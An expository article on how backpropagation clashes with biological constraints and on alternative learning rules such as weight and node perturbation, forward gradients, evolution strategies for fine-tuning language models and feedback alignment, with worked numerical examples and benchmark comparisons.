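# Brain-inspired and gradient-based learning compared: what biological constraints do and do not imply for AI design

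## How backpropagation works and what neural tissue does not allow

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes how much each adjustable number in an artificial neural network contributed to its error. Almost all modern AI systems, from image classifiers to the large language models behind chatbots, learn with it. Brains also learn by changing the strengths of their connections, but backpropagation depends on precise information from all over the network, and brain tissue does not seem able to supply it. Since the 1980s, researchers have therefore looked for learning methods closer to biology, some hoping to explain the brain and others to build better machines.

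Those aims are easy to confuse, but they raise separate questions, and answering one settles little about the others. How the brain learns is a question for neuroscience. Which method trains the best model on an ordinary computer has to be measured, and a method that loses there may still suit other hardware.

### A network small enough to work by hand

An artificial neuron is a simple function that turns several numbers into one. It multiplies each input by a *weight*, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The weight represents the strength of a synapse, the junction where one biological neuron acts on another. Neurons that work side by side form a *layer*. A layer between the input and the output is called *hidden* because the training data contain correct values for the output but not for the neurons in between.

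Training requires a *loss*, a single number that grows as the output departs from the target. The *gradient* is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this for the next example. The hard part is *credit assignment*, working out which connections to change, and how, when the error is visible only at the output.

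To derive the gradient, take a network with two layers of weights and one output. Call the inputs xᵢ, the weights into the hidden neurons wⱼᵢ, and the weights from the hidden neurons to the output vⱼ. The forward pass computes

aⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ,  hⱼ = f(aⱼ),  y = Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ,  L = ½(y − t)²

where f is the activation function, y the output, t the target and L the loss. Write e for the error, y − t. Now raise one output weight vⱼ by a tiny amount ε. The output rises by ε hⱼ, and the loss changes by e times that, so

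∂L/∂vⱼ = e hⱼ

A hidden weight acts on the loss by a longer route. Raising wⱼᵢ by ε moves aⱼ by ε xᵢ. That moves hⱼ by f′(aⱼ) times as much, where f′ is the slope of the activation function. The output then moves by vⱼ times the change in hⱼ, and the loss by e times the change in the output:

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = e vⱼ f′(aⱼ) xᵢ

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus in an order that avoids repeated work. The product e vⱼ f′(aⱼ), usually written δⱼ, is hidden neuron j's share of the error, and it is used for every weight that enters that neuron. In a deeper network, the shares in one layer are computed from those in the layer above, δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ vₖⱼ δₖ, so a single sweep from output to input yields the whole gradient. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each weight.

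For example, let f(z) = z, so that its slope is 1 everywhere, with one input x = 1, hidden weights w = (0.5, −0.5), output weights v = (1, 2) and a target of 1. The hidden activities are 0.5 and −0.5, and the output is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The error is −1.5 and the loss is 1.125. The gradient for v is the error times the hidden activities, (−0.75, 0.75). The gradient for w is the error times the output weights times the input, (−1.5, −3). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of each gradient, giving v = (1.075, 1.925) and w = (0.65, −0.2). The output rises to about 0.31 and the loss falls to about 0.24.

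The second hidden weight gets twice the correction of the first only because the output weight above it is 2, while the one above the first is 1. Much of the difficulty in reconciling backpropagation with biology comes from this dependence on the output weights.

### The objections of Grossberg and Crick

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the algorithm famous in 1986, and objections soon followed. Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared backpropagation with three other network models of cognition, including Grossberg's own adaptive resonance theory. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, restated the objection and illustrated it clearly with a circuit diagram from a 1989 article by Gail Carpenter.

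In the circuit, each hidden neuron's output splits into two branches. One runs forward through the weights, and the other feeds a "differentiator", which computes the slope f′. At the top, the circuit subtracts the actual output from the target, multiplies the difference by the slope and sends the resulting error back down. On the way down, the error has to be multiplied by the forward weights. But those weights are properties of the upward pathways' endings, and no wire in the diagram carries their values to the downward pathways, so something outside the circuit has to copy them across. This copying, called *weight transport*, is needed because the backward path must use the same weights as the forward path.

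Grossberg also criticizes backpropagation for catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new material. This criticism is about performance, so it would hold even if every neuron in the cortex could run the algorithm, and it is no reason to think the brain does not use backpropagation.

In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) reached a similar conclusion from anatomy, finding most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* quotes his conclusion that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". He pointed out that the algorithm, taken at face value, needs information to run rapidly backward along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. He also objected that one unit in these networks could excite some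 of its targets and inhibit others, which neurons in the cortex do not generally do.

Both critics were asking for *locality*. A learning rule is local if it changes a connection using only signals physically present at that connection, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins, its current strength, or a chemical that has diffused to it. The standard example is the rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb introduced in 1949, which strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the two neurons' activities. Hebb's rule uses no error signal, so it has no directed way to correct a mistake that appears several layers away.

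The list of objections has since grown. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a 2026 survey of network models and their training rules by Al Mubasher and Awad, takes three problems from Whittington and Bogacz's 2019 review, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, and adds three from deep-learning practice. One of the six, the missing derivative of a spike, is discussed later with the other physical facts. Four others appear in the worked network, and the last, replay of the past, arises only in networks with memory.

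The first difficulty is the *global error*. The synapse with weight w₁ has access to its input, x = 1, but the error of −1.5 arises at the output and depends on everything that happened downstream. Something also has to compute that error. Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, told Quanta Magazine that no teacher in the brain instructs each neuron of the motor cortex to switch on or off. In lecture slides for an MIT course, Ajemian grants that the climbing fibres of the cerebellum look like a teaching signal but finds nothing similar in the cortex.

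That last claim now looks too strong. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* cites mismatch responses, which are activity that encodes an error, in humans, monkeys, mice and birds. It also cites evidence that certain pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex act as error-coding neurons. But a mismatch response is not yet a gradient, because backpropagation requires an error with the right sign and size for each neuron, −1.5 for one hidden unit and −3 for the other.

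Weight transport would produce those two numbers. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, by Li and Benna, states that it requires every forward connection from neuron a to neuron b to be matched by a connection of the same strength from b back to a. In the worked network, the output neuron would need return connections of strength 1 and 2, which would have to become 1.075 and 1.925 after one learning step. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* reports that two-way connections between cortical neurons are much more common than chance would predict, but not always present. Where they exist, the two directions run through separate synapses, and no obvious mechanism keeps their strengths equal.

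The next two objections concern time. The first is *update locking*, which means that a layer cannot change its weights until the signal has reached the output and the error has come back to that layer. In the example, the weights w cannot change until the output has been computed, although they were used one step earlier. In a network of a hundred layers, the first layer's update has to wait for the full forward and backward passes. Ajemian adds that something must act as a clock to keep the two passes in step. The second objection is *stored activations*. The gradient for v depends on the hidden activities (0.5, −0.5) that produced the error, so the network must keep those values unchanged until the error arrives. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) cites both the separate phases and the storage as objections to backpropagation as a model of the cortex. A computer can write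 the activations to memory, but a cortical neuron would have to preserve its old activity while new sensory input keeps arriving.

*Replay of the past* makes the storage problem much worse. A network with memory feeds its own state back into itself at each time step, so a current error may be due to a much earlier state. Backpropagation through time handles this by saving every past state and treating the sequence as a very deep network, with one layer per time step and the same weights in each. The algorithm then works through the saved states in reverse. To learn this way from a thousand time steps, a brain would need to store a thousand snapshots of its activity and run through them backward.

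### What the tissue itself rules out

Behind these objections stand some plain facts about neurons, and each of them obstructs a particular step of the calculation.

Signals normally travel along an axon in one direction, from the cell body to the synapses, and *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) notes that synapses are also generally unidirectional. Backpropagation's backward pass therefore cannot use the forward connections. Errors can reach earlier layers only through a second set of connections, and weight transport is a problem only because that second set is needed.

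Neurons communicate by spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses. If a unit either fires or stays silent, the factor f′(aⱼ) is zero wherever a slight change in input leaves the output unchanged, and undefined at the threshold, where the output jumps. Neither gives backpropagation a useful slope. Spikes also make the error awkward to send, because an error can be negative, such as −1.5, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate.

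Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a regularity known as Dale's law. The worked network breaks this law in the first layer, where one input neuron has a weight of +0.5 to one hidden unit and −0.5 to the other. The law also rules out any gradient descent update that would change a weight's sign. This obstacle is among the easier ones to get around. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) describes Error Diffusion, which represents positive and negative quantities in separate populations of non-negative units and also avoids weight transport.

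Synapses also often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Backpropagation assumes that the backward pass uses the same numbers as the forward pass, and a synapse that transmits only some of the time breaks that assumption. Ajemian lists intolerance of noise among the objections, but as stated it is probably the weakest of them, since gradient descent routinely works from noisy estimates. Noise is a problem when the two passes disagree systematically or when small disagreements add up over many layers.

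Together, these facts rule out the textbook algorithm as a literal description of cortex. They don't rule out an approximation, though researchers disagree about how much that matters. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, start from the view that symmetric backward connections are "thought to be impossible in the brain" and show that a network can learn without them.

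*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) argues that scientists since Crick have wrongly believed that backpropagation and biology are incompatible. In this account, the error can exist as a change in activity over time, so no neuron needs to carry it explicitly. The cortex first settles into a prediction, then the actual outcome arrives and two-way connections spread its influence. The difference between a neuron's later and earlier activity approximates its share of the gradient, and a synapse that responds to that difference would be following a local rule.

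O'Reilly's main synaptic evidence is an experiment by Jang and colleagues on pairs of pyramidal neurons outside the living brain. The experimenters drove both neurons at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, and then at 25 or 50 for another 100. After ten repetitions, a rise from 25 to 50 had strengthened the synapse and a fall from 50 to 25 had weakened it. Steady activity at either rate produced no net change. This fits Hebb's rule badly, since the rule predicts the most strengthening where activity is highest throughout. The result supports the idea that synapses are sensitive to changes in activity. But an experiment on two artificially stimulated neurons cannot show whether the changes that occur in a working cortex carry anything like a gradient. The evidence does not justify O'Reilly's claim that only this one theory is adequate.

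### When a constraint is a lesson for design

Even if every objection holds, nothing yet follows about how to build AI, because a fact about neural tissue can be any of three things.

A biological constraint can be a limit that the brain had to work around, and the weight transport problem looks like one. In a digital computer, the forward and backward passes read the same weights from the same memory. A designer who gives this up to resemble the brain gets a less accurate gradient without any benefit.

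A method that avoids a biological constraint can also be useful on computers, which share some of the same limits. Stored activations take up memory in a data centre as they would in a brain, and layers that wait for one another waste time on any machine. Al Mubasher and Awad describe a method called synthetic gradients that reduces this waiting. A small auxiliary network at each layer predicts the error signal the layer will receive, so the layer can update early. An engineer with no interest in biology might want this, though the evidence that it works in very deep networks is limited.

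A biological constraint can also be an accident of evolution that persists because early nervous systems happened to have it. Dale's law may be an example, because two neurons with opposite effects can replace one unit whose outgoing weights have mixed signs. But nobody has shown this, and a separate inhibitory population may well have uses that a small learning experiment would not reveal.

The difficulty of copying weights can depend on the hardware. It is trivial in digital memory, but in an analogue device, where each weight is a physical property of some component, engineers have to measure the weights before copying them, so they face the same difficulty as the brain. Al Mubasher and Awad make a related point using Sara Hooker's idea of the *hardware lottery*, that a research idea succeeds partly because it suits the hardware available to test it. Today's AI chips excel at multiplying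 large, dense tables of numbers in batches, and backpropagation consists largely of such multiplications. Rules built on scattered, asynchronous local updates use the same chips poorly, so backpropagation's lead on those chips is real but partly due to the hardware.

### Fair comparisons and a test

To compare two learning rules fairly, experimenters should use the same architecture, data and amount of computation for both, and put equal effort into tuning each. Equal tuning is the easiest condition to neglect. Engineers have spent decades refining step sizes, starting weights and architectures around backpropagation, so a new rule is at a disadvantage in a standard network. The comparison favors the new rule instead if its inventors tune it for months but leave the baseline untuned.

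Published figures often fall short of this standard. Al Mubasher and Awad's survey reports a best result of 26.21% on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test with 1,000 classes, for Forward-Forward, Hinton's method of training each layer on its own objective with no backward pass. It compares this with 76.21% for a standard network trained by backpropagation. The two numbers come from different papers with different training recipes, so the learning rule may not account for the whole 50-point gap, though it very likely accounts for much of it. Computation matters just as much. The survey also describes a version of predictive coding, a scheme in which each layer predicts the activity of another, that matches backpropagation on small image tests but needs roughly a hundred times the compute, which is a disadvantage on an ordinary computer.

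Al Mubasher and Awad classify 32 pairings of an architecture with a learning rule. Sixteen use exact gradients computed across the whole network, and another seven use approximate or indirect gradients. These counts depend on what they chose to include, so their account of what would change their minds is more useful. They say a strictly local rule would do so if it matched backpropagation's accuracy on full ImageNet, or on a GPT-style language model, with comparable training compute.

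Under the survey's definition, a "strictly local" rule may not send an error signal back through the network in any form, whether the return path uses copied weights, random weights or weights that have learned to line up with the forward ones. A method could therefore avoid weight transport completely, equal backpropagation on ImageNet and still not qualify. Hebbian rules qualify, as do rules that use signals inside a neuron's own dendrites, the branches that receive its input. The survey sets no numerical limit on how close "matching" must be or how far compute may differ, so people could disagree about a near miss. This has not mattered so far, because the survey found no demonstration to dispute. The most capable dendritic rule in its tables had been tried only on small image tests and subsets of ImageNet.

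## Learning from random perturbations and a single score

The simplest way to avoid carrying errors back through a network is to send back only one number. Each weight or neuron varies slightly at random, and every synapse receives the same score for the network's resulting performance. If the score improves, each synapse moves in the direction of its random change, and if the score gets worse, it moves the opposite way. This single number is a *scalar signal*, whereas backpropagation produces a *vector signal*, with a separate value for each neuron.

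The brain could plausibly supply both the random perturbations and the score. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, points out that synapses fluctuate spontaneously and that chemicals associated with reward can regulate how synapses change. The method copies no weights and sends nothing backward along an axon, but it is slow, and this problem gets worse as the network grows.

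### Weight perturbation, node perturbation and REINFORCE

*Weight perturbation* runs the network on a batch of examples and records the loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights. It then adds a small random number to every weight, runs the same batch again, removes the noise and updates the weights by

Δθ = −(η/σ²) [L(θ + ξ) − L(θ)] ξ

Here ξ is the list of random numbers, σ their standard deviation and η the step size. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) notes that the whole update can happen inside the synapse, which needs only its own perturbation and the global score.

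The small network from the previous section has hidden weights (0.5, −0.5), output weights (1, 2) and a loss of 1.125. If the noise on the hidden weights is (+0.1, −0.1), the output falls to −0.6 and the loss rises to 1.28, so the rule reverses both changes, lowering the first weight and raising the second. Backpropagation would raise both. The rule moves the first weight the wrong way because the second has twice the effect on the output, and the single score reflects only their combined effect. Over many random draws such mistakes cancel, and the average update follows the gradient.

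*Node perturbation* adds the noise to each neuron's summed input aⱼ instead. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) gives an update of this form, which in the earlier notation is

Δwⱼᵢ = −(η/σ²) (L′ − L) ξⱼ xᵢ

where L′ is the loss with the noise present. The factor xᵢ enters for the same reason as in backpropagation. The synapse therefore has to multiply the score by two local quantities, its neuron's noise and its own input, and on a chip this takes an extra multiplication circuit.

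Ronald Williams, one of the three who made backpropagation famous, published a more general rule in 1992 under the name *REINFORCE*. It suits neurons that either fire or stay silent. Let neuron j fire (sⱼ = 1) with probability pⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−aⱼ)) and otherwise stay silent (sⱼ = 0). The derivative of the log-probability of what the neuron actually did, with respect to aⱼ, works out to sⱼ − pⱼ, and the update is

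Δwⱼᵢ = η (R − b) (sⱼ − pⱼ) xᵢ

where R is the reward and b a baseline, such as the recent average reward. If a neuron with a 20% chance of firing does fire, and the reward beats the baseline, its active inputs strengthen by an amount proportional to 0.8. Had it stayed silent, they would have weakened in proportion to 0.2. The baseline does not bias the result, because sⱼ − pⱼ averages zero. Nor does the rule need the derivative of a spike, since the probability of firing changes smoothly even though the spike does not.

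The three rules are closely related. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle, which is to draw something at random and multiply the score by the derivative of the log-probability of the draw. With Gaussian noise on the weights, that derivative is ξ/σ², which gives weight perturbation.

### Why a single score teaches slowly

Let g be the gradient for n weights and u a list of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. For very small noise, the loss changes along u at the rate g·u, the sum of the products gᵢuᵢ, so one trial gives the estimate

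ĝ = (g·u) u

The product uᵢuⱼ averages 1 when i and j are the same weight and 0 otherwise, so the average of ĝ is exactly g. To find the variance, turn the axes so that g points along the first one. The squared length of the estimate is then |g|² u₁² (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²). The term u₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the other n − 1 products averages 1, which makes (n + 2)|g|² in total. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves

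total variance = (n + 1) |g|²

The gradient for the two hidden weights was (−1.5, −3), with squared length 2.25 + 9 = 11.25. The variance is therefore 3 × 11.25 = 33.75. Its square root, about 5.8, is the typical size of the error in a single trial, so even with two weights the error is typically larger than the gradient, which has length 3.35. Averaging P independent trials divides the variance by P, and the number of trials needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of weights.

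The noise also limits the step size. If the loss curves upward equally in all directions, the best step size after a single trial is n + 2 times smaller than with the true gradient, and so is the expected progress per step.

Inoue tested weight perturbation on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The network had 100 hidden neurons and about 79,500 adjustable numbers. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer had earlier reached 92.3% with weight perturbation and 97.7% with gradient descent after 50,000 updates. With larger batches and about 450,000 updates, Inoue reached roughly 97% with weight perturbation, while backpropagation peaked early at 97.5–98%. Weight perturbation can therefore exceed 92.3%, but at 4,000 images per batch the longer run took 30,000 passes through the training set. After ten passes, weight perturbation scored 90.2% and backpropagation 97.4%.

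Deeper networks did worse. A network with five hidden layers reached 73.1% after ten passes, and in longer training it collapsed with batches of 4,000 and reached about 93% with batches of 10,000. Inoue also proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, weight perturbation can follow a given run of gradient descent arbitrarily closely if it averages enough trials at every step, but the theorem does not guarantee that the number of trials needed is practical.

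Perturbing neurons instead of weights reduces n. The first layer of Inoue's network has 78,400 weights but only 100 neurons, so node perturbation must separate the effects of only 100 random numbers. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) attributes the lower variance to building in the fact that the loss depends on a layer's weights only through that layer's output. This reduces n by a factor of roughly the number of inputs per neuron, so the worked network, with its single input, would gain nothing.

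Node perturbation's advantage over weight perturbation can also disappear when a task extends over time. Node perturbation draws fresh noise for each neuron at each moment, whereas one perturbation of the weights can last for the whole trial. Züge and colleagues found that weight perturbation can do as well or better on such tasks. Other researchers have tried to improve the conditions for node perturbation. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) combines it with a procedure that removes correlations between activities, and Inoue notes that a 2026 revision reports much better learning in multi-layer networks.

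### Forward gradients and their repair

Subtracting two nearly equal losses is prone to rounding error. *Forward-mode automatic differentiation* avoids the subtraction by computing g·u exactly in one forward pass, with no backward pass. Each unit passes on its value and the rate at which that value would change if the weights moved along u. At the output, this rate is the slope of the loss along u, and multiplying it by u gives what Baydin and colleagues in 2022 called a *forward gradient*. The factor of n + 1 remains because the slope is still a single number from one random direction, and the derivation above already assumed that it was exact.

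Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, reduced n itself. They perturbed activities instead of weights. They also split the network by depth into blocks, by position into image patches, and by channel into groups of neurons, and gave each part its own loss. Each loss then provided the learning signal for only a few perturbed quantities. One of their larger networks had about a quarter of a million local losses.

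They tested the method on MNIST, on CIFAR-10, a small image test with 10 classes, and on ImageNet. These are the test errors in percent, so lower is better:

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backpropagation, one loss at the output | 2.41 | 33.62 | 36.82 |
| Backpropagation within blocks, local losses | 2.81 | 33.84 | 54.37 |
| Forward gradient, perturbed weights | 8.56 | 55.95 | 97.71 |
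| Forward gradient, perturbed activities | 3.76 | 59.72 | 98.83 |
| Forward gradient, perturbed activities, local losses | 2.55 | 30.68 | 58.37 |

Without local losses, the forward gradient learned almost nothing on ImageNet, where random guessing gives an error of 99.9%. Adding local losses let it learn a good deal, but its error was still 21.55 percentage points higher than ordinary backpropagation's.

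The method in the second row of the table uses exact gradients but still falls 17.55 points behind because of its local losses. Noise in the forward gradient accounts for only the remaining 4 points of the gap. The repair therefore removed most of the variance problem but introduced a new one, because layers trained on separate objectives don't work well together on a hard task.

On CIFAR-10, the repaired method outperformed a weak backpropagation baseline. The test left out the usual random alterations of the images, and backpropagation fitted the training images perfectly but generalised poorly. The repaired method also loses much of the biological simplicity of a single broadcast score, because it needs a great many local scores, uses the same weights for different parts of the image, and still trains the last layer by backpropagation.

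### Evolution strategies for language models

On the variance formula alone, weight perturbation should be hopeless for a language model with billions of weights. Recent experiments have nevertheless used it with some success, under the name *evolution strategies*. The method creates a population of N noisy copies of the model, scores each, and moves the weights by the average of the noise, weighted by the scores:

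Δθ = (α/N) Σₖ Zₖ εₖ

where α is the step size, εₖ the noise in copy k and Zₖ its score, rescaled so that the population has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They used a population of only 30, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller models. To save memory, they stored the random seeds instead of the noise and regenerated the noise one layer at a time.

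Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning for language models. Evolution strategies raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 55.1%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 started at 8.1% and reached 61.2% with evolution strategies and 51.3% with reinforcement learning. The smallest Qwen model rose from 0.1% to 14.4%, compared with at most 0.5% for reinforcement learning. All methods used the same number of training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues also tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used a single setting for evolution strategies, so poorly tuned baselines are unlikely to explain the difference.

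But PPO and GRPO also learn from a sparse score, not from the detailed errors of ordinary supervised training. Both descend from REINFORCE. They vary the words a model chooses, score the finished answer, and use backpropagation to work out how to change the weights so that good answers become more likely. Qiu and colleagues suggest that noise at every word makes this signal erratic, whereas evolution strategies draw noise once for each copy of the model, which then produces its answer without further randomness.

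A second obstacle was hardware, because giving every copy its own full set of noise means moving very large tables of numbers through memory. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix from a few pairs of random vectors, often a single pair. With a single pair, an m-by-n matrix needs m + n random numbers instead of mn. The copies also share most of the computation. These savings let them train at up to 91% of the speed at which the model runs when it is only producing answers.

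The researchers used EGGROLL to fine-tune RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models that use little memory and so leave room for large populations. On Countdown, given equal time on one GPU, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel, compared with 64 for GRPO. In 12 hours on 32 GPUs, EGGROLL improved a 14-billion-parameter model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition. GRPO did not fit in memory at that size. On Qwen transformers, which lack RWKV's memory advantage, the two methods performed similarly.

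Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that full Gaussian noise on one matrix has a variance factor of mn + 1, the formula derived above, and that simplified noise built from r pairs of vectors adds 2(m + n + 1)/r to it. For a single pair and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the increase is 0.098%. They also averaged gradient estimates from 8,192 random directions in 256-weight blocks of a Qwen3 model. The cosine similarity to the backpropagated gradient, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.980 to 0.984. The variance formula predicts almost exactly this much remaining error, so at this scale the estimates do converge on the gradient.

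Their own variant, LOO-ROLL, uses computation more efficiently. EGGROLL tests each direction twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted. LOO-ROLL tests it once and compares the score with the average of the rest of the population. After equal training time, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 79.1% with LOO-ROLL and 71.2% with EGGROLL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the harder MATH-500, it scored 52.8% with LOO-ROLL and 44.7% with EGGROLL. The MATH-500 runs used two H100 processors for about 29 hours, in which LOO-ROLL made 523 updates on average, compared with 200 for EGGROLL. Kaya and Hashemi did not run GRPO for comparison.

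Training from scratch has taken far more compute. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with six layers of 256 units and 8-bit integer weights, to predict text one character at a time. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the network reached a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation, but training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With a population of 2, the error was much higher.

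This result shows that evolution strategies can train a model that is awkward to train with backpropagation, but it is weak evidence about which learning rule is better. The two networks had different architectures, and the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, although engineers normally use optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Both scores are also poor for language models, since large ones get below 1 bit per byte.

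### Do only a few directions matter?

For a population of 30 and a model with 7 billion weights, the variance formula implies that the update is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of less than 0.0001. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such updates may still work because language models have a low *intrinsic dimension*. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning can succeed while varying the weights along only a small number of directions.

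The idea makes sense mathematically, because an error in the weights does harm only if it changes the loss. Let cᵢ be the curvature of the loss along each of its principal directions and c_g the curvature along the gradient. Near the current weights, a step based on one random trial changes the loss on average by

−η|g|² + ½η²|g|² (Σᵢ cᵢ + 2c_g)

The first term is the progress made, and the second is how much curvature reduces it. If every direction has the same curvature c, the bracket equals (n + 2)c, which gives the slowdown found earlier. If the loss curves strongly in only a thousand directions and is flat in the rest, the slowdown is a factor of about a thousand, regardless of the total number of weights. The estimate is just as inaccurate as before, but most of its error lies in the flat directions, where it does no harm.

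The contrast between fine-tuning and training from scratch fits this explanation. A trained model already has most of the needed abilities, and 30 copies can be enough to adjust it. Sarkar and colleagues' untrained network needed a far larger population, but it also differed in architecture, task and number format. A cleaner test would measure how large a population the same model needs at several stages of its training, but none of these papers did that.

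When Kaya and Hashemi gave LOO-ROLL the same number of evaluations as EGGROLL, its estimates had about half the squared error of EGGROLL's, but in 13 of 14 settings the final results did not differ reliably. This is what we would expect if most of the error is harmless. However, they kept EGGROLL's step size, so LOO-ROLL could not use its more accurate estimates to take longer steps, and the result is compatible with other explanations.

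The harmless region is limited, since raising the noise level from 0.001 to 0.004 in their smaller models cut the average reward by 70 to 100%. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using 200 training prompts per task, and found that the two methods reached similar accuracy through solutions with different geometry. We would expect this if much of the random movement does not affect performance. The few-directions explanation is probably right in outline, but nobody has measured how many directions these tasks need.

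### Rebuilding backpropagation from noise

A random perturbation can reveal more than a single score if one also observes the activity inside the network. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, July 2026) used noise to recover the weights that backpropagation needs for its backward pass, adapting earlier work that used noise to align feedback weights.

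Each hidden unit in Ikemoto's network compares its input with two fresh random thresholds and fires only when the input lies between them. Without noise it never fires. The network runs 64 times on each example and averages the outputs, so every unit fluctuates even while the example stays fixed. The fluctuations of unit i then pass through its weight to unit j in the next layer, which gives an estimate of that weight:

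Ŵⱼᵢ = Cov(dⱼ, zᵢ) / Var(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the output of unit i and dⱼ the summed input of unit j. Because the weights are the same for every example, the method can pool its measurements over the whole batch. It also estimates each unit's slope by counting how often the unit would fire if its input were slightly higher or lower. With these two estimates in hand, it sends the output error back through the layers using the ordinary backpropagation formula.

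The new method learned the curve sin(x) with a mean squared error of 0.00056, against 0.00057 for backpropagation. On Friedman #1, a standard regression problem with five inputs, its error was 0.00033, against 0.00030. On two tests that require separating interleaved or nested shapes, its errors were 0.00044 and 0.00242, against 0.00035 and 0.00202 for backpropagation, and both methods classified every point correctly. Node perturbation on the same networks had errors roughly 50 to 430 times larger than the new method's. Ikemoto also tried relating each unit's fluctuations directly to the loss. That version's error stalled at 0.035 on sin(x), and taking more samples did not help, because compressing all the downstream effects into one score introduces a systematic error.

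Ikemoto then used 1,000 training and 1,000 test images from MNIST. With two hidden layers, the method scored 88.7% and backpropagation 89.1%. With four, the scores were 86.3% and 88.2%, and a more structured form of noise raised the method's score to 87.1%. The method's accuracy fell with depth because noise from early layers makes the units in a later layer fluctuate together, so the effect of one unit distorts the estimated weight of its neighbour. With four layers, the least accurate hidden-layer update had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 to the backpropagation update, or 0.83 with the structured noise.

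The 64 repetitions take a lot of computation on an ordinary computer. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, Ikemoto counts about 104 million simple additions and 1.06 million multiplications per update. Standard backpropagation on a noiseless network of the same size takes 1.61 million multiplications and none of those additions. Simple additions suit cheap digital circuits, but Ikemoto has not measured the energy use or speed of such a chip. Ikemoto also does not offer the learning rule as a model of the brain. The method does not copy the forward weights, but it has to estimate and store a second set, and the errors still travel backward through that set.

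## Sending errors back through random or learned weights

Ikemoto's network sent its errors back through a second set of weights, which it had estimated from noise. A network can also learn when the backward weights start out unrelated to the forward ones and never change. Exact copies are therefore unnecessary, and the debate about weight transport is now about how closely the two sets of weights have to agree, and whether local rules can bring them that close. Almost any degree of agreement is enough for small tasks, but large tasks require close agreement.

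### Fixed random feedback

*Feedback alignment*, the method that Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the forward weights in the backward pass with fixed random numbers. A hidden neuron's share of the error becomes

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ Bⱼₖ δₖ

where Bⱼₖ is the feedback weight from neuron k in the layer above to neuron j. The rest of the calculation stays as it was. In particular, the output weights still follow their true gradient, because the error reaches them without passing through any feedback weights.

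In the small worked network, with hidden weights w and output weights v, backpropagation multiplied the error by v = (1, 2) on its way back. Suppose fixed feedback weights b = (1, −1) take the place of v, so that the second hidden neuron receives an error with the wrong sign. With a step size of 0.1, the first five steps go as follows:

| Step | w | v | Output | Loss | Angle between v and b |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
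| 0 | (0.50, −0.50) | (1.00, 2.00) | −0.50 | 1.125 | 108° |
| 1 | (0.65, −0.65) | (1.08, 1.93) | −0.55 | 1.21 | 106° |
| 2 | (0.81, −0.81) | (1.18, 1.82) | −0.52 | 1.16 | 102° |
| 3 | (0.96, −0.96) | (1.30, 1.70) | −0.39 | 0.96 | 98° |
| 4 | (1.10, −1.10) | (1.43, 1.57) | −0.15 | 0.66 | 93° |
| 5 | (1.21, −1.21) | (1.56, 1.44) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 88° |

With random feedback, the loss first rises, then eventually falls to zero. Learning is much slower here than with backpropagation, which reached a loss of 0.24 after a single step.

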